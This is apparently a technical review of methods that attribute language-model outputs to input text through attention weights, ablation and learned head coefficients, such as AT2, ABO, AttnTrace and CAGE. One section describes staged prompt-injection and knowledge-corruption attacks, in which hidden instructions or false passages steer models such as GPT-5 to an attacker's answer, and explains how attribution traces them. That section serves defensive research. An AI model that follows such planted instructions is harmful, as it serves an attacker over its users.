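| Attention × vector length | Setting value vectors to zero: better than raw attention | Word alignments |
| Contribution weights | Setting value vectors to zero: best of the scores compared | How well attention, length and direction each predict the contribution weight |
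| Effective attention | Not tested by Brunner and colleagues | Raw attention |
| Efficient attention | Replacing the weights changes the prediction | Adversarial attention |

Naim and Asher report that original and adversarial weights with the same prediction have the same efficient attention, and that swapping in a different efficient attention changes the prediction. This result is weaker than it looks because, if the value vectors are the same, two sets of weights have the same efficient attention exactly when they give the same head output. Most of the result therefore follows from the algebra, and the result doesn't show that the highest-scoring tokens are the important ones.

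Some of the figures for contribution weights also compare one internal score with another. With the first token excluded, attention alone explains 45% of the variance in the 8-billion-parameter Llama's contribution weights, attention times length explains 58%, and attention times direction explains 83%. This is good evidence that direction matters more than length inside a layer, but not that either improves an explanation of the output.

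The tests of rollout and flow are the only ones that changed the input text, and they are also the oldest and smallest. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and used no benchmark independent of the network they were explaining. It omits flow from its own experiments because flow was too slow.

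The tests on value vectors can't fill this gap because they identify the hidden states that a layer depends on, and in the middle of a network such a state may consist mostly of information from other words. Huang and Chan compare methods more directly by altering the input embeddings. One of the methods they tested, Value Zeroing, sets a token's value vector to zero and measures the effect, so it accounts for the vector's length and direction. Its average sufficiency was only 0.002 higher than that of raw last-layer attention in both of their language models. Its comprehensiveness was 0.002 lower in one and 0.009 higher in the other. Correcting for value vectors made almost no difference there, so someone who replaces a raw heatmap with a corrected one still has to test it by changing the words.

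## Learning which heads to trust in a language model

A review classifier makes one prediction per text, but a language model answering a question about a document makes a new prediction for every token of its answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Someone checking the answer usually wants to know which passages of the document, or which steps of the model's own reasoning, led to a particular sentence. Averaging the attention weights over all heads identifies these sources well for some models and badly for others, so researchers have started using ablation experiments to learn how much each head should count.

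### When earlier outputs become inputs

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model is about to write "noir", its input includes "Le chien est", which helps it predict the next word. If those French words can be scored, they get most of the score. If only the prompt can be scored, the score goes to "black". Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, because the first compares all the words in the input and the second compares only those in the prompt.

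Nguyen therefore asks researchers to state five things with every attribution: the quantity it explains, what stays fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive a score. Leaving these out can lead to what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a report, and the attribution falls mostly on the words of the summary just before the error. It would be a mistake to conclude that the report played no part, because the scores only show what helped to predict the next word. To find out which part of the report contributed, a developer has to keep the summary up to the error fixed and score only the report.

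Nguyen measured the problem with integrated gradients on an open model, OLMoE, and 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier answer tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens 36%, much of it on an attention sink at the start. Holding the answer tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens. Explaining the log-probability of the output token instead of its raw score before the softmax changed the ranking by a similar amount, with a correlation of 0.57.

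Raw attention weights can't reflect these choices. Leaving the answer tokens out of the heatmap doesn't change how the prompt tokens rank, and the weights don't depend on which token the model then picks. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) mention a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, and expect it to attend to words relevant to either. The heatmap at the position where the model makes this prediction is the same for both words.

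### Fitting a separate model to each answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that a source, which can be a sentence or a single token, influenced an answer if removing it makes that answer much less probable. Their earlier method, ContextCite, adapts LIME to estimate this influence for one answer at a time. Their experiments use between 32 and 256 ablations per answer, each of which removes a random set of sources, half of them on average. ContextCite's linear model predicts the log-odds of the original answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of its probability $p$, because log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better.

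The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so it can work with fewer ablations than there are sources if the answer depends on only a few sources.

The linear model is a surrogate that approximates the language model's behaviour on this one example. Its coefficients apply only to the sentences of this document, so explaining another answer takes at least 32 more runs.

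### Attribution with Attention

Attribution with Attention (AT2) keeps the linear surrogate but doesn't fit a coefficient for each source. It calculates each source's score from the attention weights, using one coefficient per head that stays the same for every text:

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $i$, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. The surrogate predicts the result of an ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain. The only unknowns are the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, one per head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its surrogate has 1,024 coefficients.

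To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, for a total of about 64,000 forward passes. They started with equal coefficients, which correspond to plain averaging, and adjusted them to maximise the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the actual log-odds. The training used single tokens as sources and whole sentences as the outputs to explain.

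They removed a source by masking its tokens in every layer and head. Unlike ablation at a single attention layer, this also keeps the source's content out of the hidden states at other positions. The coefficients can therefore be larger for heads whose attention weights track the effect of the text itself, even if hidden states mix information from many tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran tests on two tasks. In context attribution, the sources come from a supplied document. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini on this task, using news summaries and three sets of questions. In thought attribution, the sources include the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Here they tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, using questions about short passages and about opinions on world affairs. Each data set contributed 400 test examples.

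The evaluation used two measures. The top-5 drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the five sources with the highest scores. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation, across random ablations of the sources, between the answer's actual probability and the summed scores of the remaining sources. The top-5 drop depends only on which five sources score highest, while the linear datamodeling score also depends on the relative sizes of the scores.

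AT2 did better than plain averaging and the gradient norm, and about as well as per-example surrogates that used many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-Mini, where plain averaging did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task. Coefficients trained on tokens also worked for sentences.

The comparison with gradients is slightly biased towards AT2, because AT2's training objective is almost the same as the second measure. The comparison with plain averaging is more informative. Both methods use the same attention weights, so the difference must come from the coefficients, and the test examples were new.

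Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a forward pass, even when the software has to recompute attention weights it didn't store. But training takes 64,000 passes, as many as a surrogate would need to explain 2,000 answers with 32 ablations each, or 250 answers with 256 each. Training therefore saves time only when there are more answers than that to explain, and running the ablations is faster for a single answer.

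Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten prompts. On HotpotQA, where each question comes with several passages but depends on only two, they kept the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than they did with passages chosen by plain averaging or by a surrogate with 32 ablations.

### An example with two heads

In this invented example, a model with two heads reads three sentences. S is "The library opened in 1911", T is "It has two reading rooms" and U is "The town lies on a river". The model then answers a question with "It opened in 1911". The attention not on S, T or U goes to the question. The last column uses coefficients of 0.9 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2.

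| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (opening date) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.455 |
| T (reading rooms) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| U (river) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.105 |

Plain averaging gives the river the highest score. To see why training would move away from it, suppose that removing one sentence at a time leaves the answer with these log-odds:

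| Sentences kept | Log-odds of the answer | Predicted by plain average | Predicted with 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.560 |
| S and U | 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| T and U | −1.0 | 0.450 | 0.210 |

The plain average's predictions correlate with the log-odds at 0.28, and coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the correlation to exactly 1. Training would show that head 1 attends to what the answer depends on and head 2 doesn't.

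Coefficients of 9 and 1 would work equally well, because correlation doesn't depend on scale or measure the size of the effect. If the three log-odds were 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4, the correlation would still be 1, but removing the opening date would only lower the answer's probability from 0.82 to 0.80. This could happen if the model had learned the date in training and relied little on the document. An AT2 heatmap would look the same whether the effect was large or this small, so a claim that the answer depended on the darkest sentence should be tested by removing that sentence and running the model again.

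### The weights need an interpreter

AT2's results show that attention weights can contain information about what a model uses even when their average correlates poorly with ablation. In Phi-3.5-Mini, averaging obscured this information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words.

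But AT2 needed ablations to learn which heads to trust. The attention weights alone gave no reason to prefer head 1 to head 2 in the invented example. AT2 therefore supports the claim that attention contains usable evidence about a prediction, but it doesn't support treating a raw attention heatmap as an explanation. Because AT2 uses ablation as its reference, its scores also share ablation's weaknesses, such as relying on unnatural texts with words missing.

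The coefficients are also specific to one model. If a second model had the same two heads in the opposite order, coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the river 0.545 and the opening date 0.095. Real models have no matching order of heads. The large coefficients for Phi-3.5-Mini were mostly in the middle layers, while those for the other two models were spread more evenly. Anyone using AT2 on a new model has to repeat the training, so the method is model-specific, even though the same procedure works on any transformer.

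Linear scores can't represent redundant evidence, such as two sentences that state the same fact. AT2 also can't distinguish "cat" from "dog" when the model is choosing between them, because its coefficients are the same for every output.

Researchers are also applying attribution learned from interventions to the internal components of models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares its learned scores for attention heads and feed-forward layers with integrated gradients, and reports higher values on all ten tasks, including ones with Llama and Qwen models. Those scores are for a model's components, so they don't measure whether a heatmap picks out the right words.

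### Needles in long prompts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged over ordinary documents, where nobody knows in advance which words matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, built prompts in which they knew which words mattered. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long unrelated text and asked for the password. They then calculated the hit ratio, the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. The unrelated text should get almost none of the score.

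The table gives hit ratios in percent for two models. Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | LLaMA-2 7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2 7B, 4,000 | Mistral 7B, 1,000 | Mistral 7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 17.73 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
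| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |

Much of the decline comes from the growing number of distractors, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a collapse in accuracy. The relevant parts stay at about 75 tokens as the prompt grows, so even if each relevant token scored ten times as much as each distractor, the hit ratio for a prompt of 10,000 tokens would be only 7%. Comparing the average scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens removes this effect. By this measure, AT2 on Mistral separates the two groups better in the longer prompt. The average relevant token scores 3.3 times as much as the average distractor at 1,000 tokens and 8.2 times as much at 10,000.

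The hit ratio is still relevant to how people can misread heatmaps. In the long prompt, 94% of AT2's total score lies on text unrelated to the password, so a long passage can look important when its scores are added up, even if no part of it is. At 1,000 tokens, AT2's heatmap already had visible colour on punctuation and common words such as "the".

A pruning test avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. When they removed half, Qwen3-14B answered 81.7% of questions correctly with ABO's ranking and 81.2% with AT2's. When they removed 95%, accuracy was 51.2% with ABO, 36.2% with AT2 and 10.1% with the gradient norm. AT2's ranking is therefore much better than the gradient's, but pruning with it removes needed words when only a small part of the prompt can stay.

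ABO doesn't read the existing weights. It adds a number $\alpha_i$ to the attention scores of each token $i$, the same in every head and layer, and adjusts these numbers by gradient steps to minimise

$$-\log p(\text{target}\mid\alpha)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards extra attention that makes the target token more probable, and the second penalizes extra attention, so only useful tokens keep the extra attention. The learned $\alpha_i$ are the attributions. Early versions with separate values for each head and layer were less stable and no more accurate.

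Zhang and colleagues motivate the method with a prompt that contains three conflicting passwords. The model preferred the first one, "Yin". As they increased attention to the second message, the probability of its password, "Vin", rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer flipped. Changing attention can therefore change the output. But if the second message had repeated "Yin", more attention to it would presumably have made "Yin" more probable too, even if the model had originally relied only on the first message. A high ABO score therefore means that a token could support the output if it received more attention, even if the model didn't use it in the original run.

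ABO also needs a separate optimisation for every output. Zhang and colleagues concede that this takes a lot of computation at scale and that results can vary between runs.

### Tracing planted text

Planted text provides another reference that doesn't depend on ablation. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document so that a language model will follow it. In a knowledge corruption attack, someone adds false passages to a database that the model consults. When researchers stage the attack themselves, they know which passages an explanation should identify as the cause.

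Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) staged both kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B in *AttnTrace*, planting five passages or instructions per question. Each method selected five passages as most responsible for the wrong answer. The table gives each method's precision (the share of selected passages that were malicious) and time per answer.

| Method | Hidden instructions (MuSiQue): precision | Seconds | False passages (Natural Questions): precision | Seconds |
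|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.96 | 8.5 |

AT2 does better than the plain average on hidden instructions but worse on false passages. The other data sets show the same pattern, with gains of 0.14 on two more sets of hidden instructions and losses of 0.09 and 0.24 on two more sets of false passages. Wang and colleagues used AT2's default settings and suspect that the important heads differ from task to task. These results limit the finding that general training data are good enough. Anyone applying learned coefficients to a new kind of text should first check them against a few ablations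 on that text.

Leave-one-out fails because removing one planted passage leaves four others that still produce the wrong answer. Running the model on each passage separately works very well here and doesn't use attention weights, but Wang and colleagues note that it does worse when passages mislead the model only in combination.

Redundancy also affects attention. Suppose that in one head's softmax, each planted passage has an exponential of 9 and everything else totals 3. A single planted passage gets a weight of 9/12 = 0.75, but each of five gets only 9/48 = 0.19. Wang and colleagues call this dispersion, and prove that the upper limit on the largest weight falls as the number of similar tokens grows. The passages keep the same order within this head because all the weights shrink in proportion, but averaging across heads can change the order. If a second head gives the planted text no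 weight and a harmless passage 0.40, a single planted passage averages 0.375 and ranks above the harmless passage's 0.20, but each of five averages 0.09 and ranks below it.

AttnTrace deals with this by showing the model shorter versions of the prompt. It draws 30 random selections of 40% of the passages, so that a typical selection contains two of the five planted ones, and averages each passage's score over the selections. It also scores a passage by only its five most attended tokens, because most tokens in an influential passage get little attention. The final average divides by 30 even though a passage appears in about 12 selections, give or take 3, so some differences between scores arise because some passages were, by chance, drawn more often than others. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove these differences.

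Wang and colleagues also traced answers from models whose attention weights they couldn't see. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt and GPT-5's answer, and read Llama's attention weights instead. When each prompt contained three planted instructions, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 60% of cases. After they removed the five passages that Llama's attention pointed to, GPT-5 never gave the attacker's answer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the rate fell from 59% to 3%.

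One model's attention can therefore identify text that determined another model's output, which is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's idea of transfer. But the planted instructions contain the wrong answer word for word, so a model can find them just by matching the answer to the prompt. A plain text search for the answer would be a useful baseline. The result also does not show where GPT-5's own attention went, and only the removal test on GPT-5 confirmed the cause.

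Computing Shapley values took more than seven minutes per answer on MuSiQue. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this faster by replacing the model with a nearest-neighbour vote. The method stores an embedding of the words before each token in the document, finds the stored entries most similar to the current point in the answer, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. An algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for such a vote in polynomial time, without sampling. The paper reports accuracy gains of 11 to 23% over earlier methods at finding the evidence for single words in an answer.

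However, the values are exact only for the vote, and the language model may work differently. A document token can receive a positive value only if it is identical to the answer token, since otherwise it votes for something else. The method can point to the "21" in a football report that matches "21 yards" in the answer, but it can't credit the word "shortest" for leading the model to that number. This makes it better suited to finding citations than to explaining how the model chose its answer.

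### Following a chain of reasoning back to the prompt

When a model reasons before it answers, the answer often just restates the last lines of the reasoning. AT2's thought attribution can point to those lines, but a user may want to know which parts of the prompt the lines came from. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence through the intermediate sentences with a method called CAGE.

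CAGE takes any attribution method and scores every earlier sentence, prompt and output alike, for its effect on each generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scores, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Suppose a prompt has sentences P and Q, and the model writes a step and then an answer. P's direct influence on the step is 0.8 and Q's is 0.2. The direct influences on the answer are 0.1 from P, 0.3 from Q and 0.6 from the step. Q therefore has three times as much direct influence on the answer as P. But P has more total influence once we include its effect through the step, because its total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, while Q's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

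This is the calculation behind attention rollout, applied to generated sentences instead of layers, and it has similar weaknesses. Setting negative scores to zero discards evidence against an answer. The prompt's scores for a single output sentence always sum to 1, so they can't show that the model answered mostly from what it learned in training. Walker and Ewetz accept these assumptions as a simplification and report that the results were much worse when they allowed negative scores or skipped the rescaling.

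They tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, which used school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, they measured the proportion of needed sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE raised this proportion in 17 of 20 comparisons. With attention multiplied by integrated gradients as the underlying method, it rose from 0.518 to 0.621 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama but only from 0.148 to 0.153 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The measure may favour CAGE a little, because passing scores through many sentences tends to even them out.

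In deletion tests, where lower is better, CAGE improved every method on every data set, but the choice of underlying method often mattered more. On long, multi-step questions, CAGE improved the larger Llama's attention-based scores from 0.470 to 0.418, while replacing one sentence at a time scored 0.341 without CAGE and 0.307 with it. Walker and Ewetz left surrogates such as AT2 out of the comparison. AT2 could supply the scores for each sentence with little compute, and the rescaling would remove their arbitrary scale.

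Anyone testing for such indirect influence has to state what they hold fixed, as Nguyen recommends. Suppose the prompt contains "Tom has 5 apples and buys 3", the reasoning contains "5 + 3 = 8", and the answer is 8. If we delete the prompt sentence but keep the reasoning, the answer stays just as probable, so the sentence seems irrelevant. To detect its influence, we have to measure the joint probability of the original reasoning and answer without the sentence. Letting the model write new reasoning is a different test, because it shows what the model would do without the sentence and no longer explains the answer it gave.
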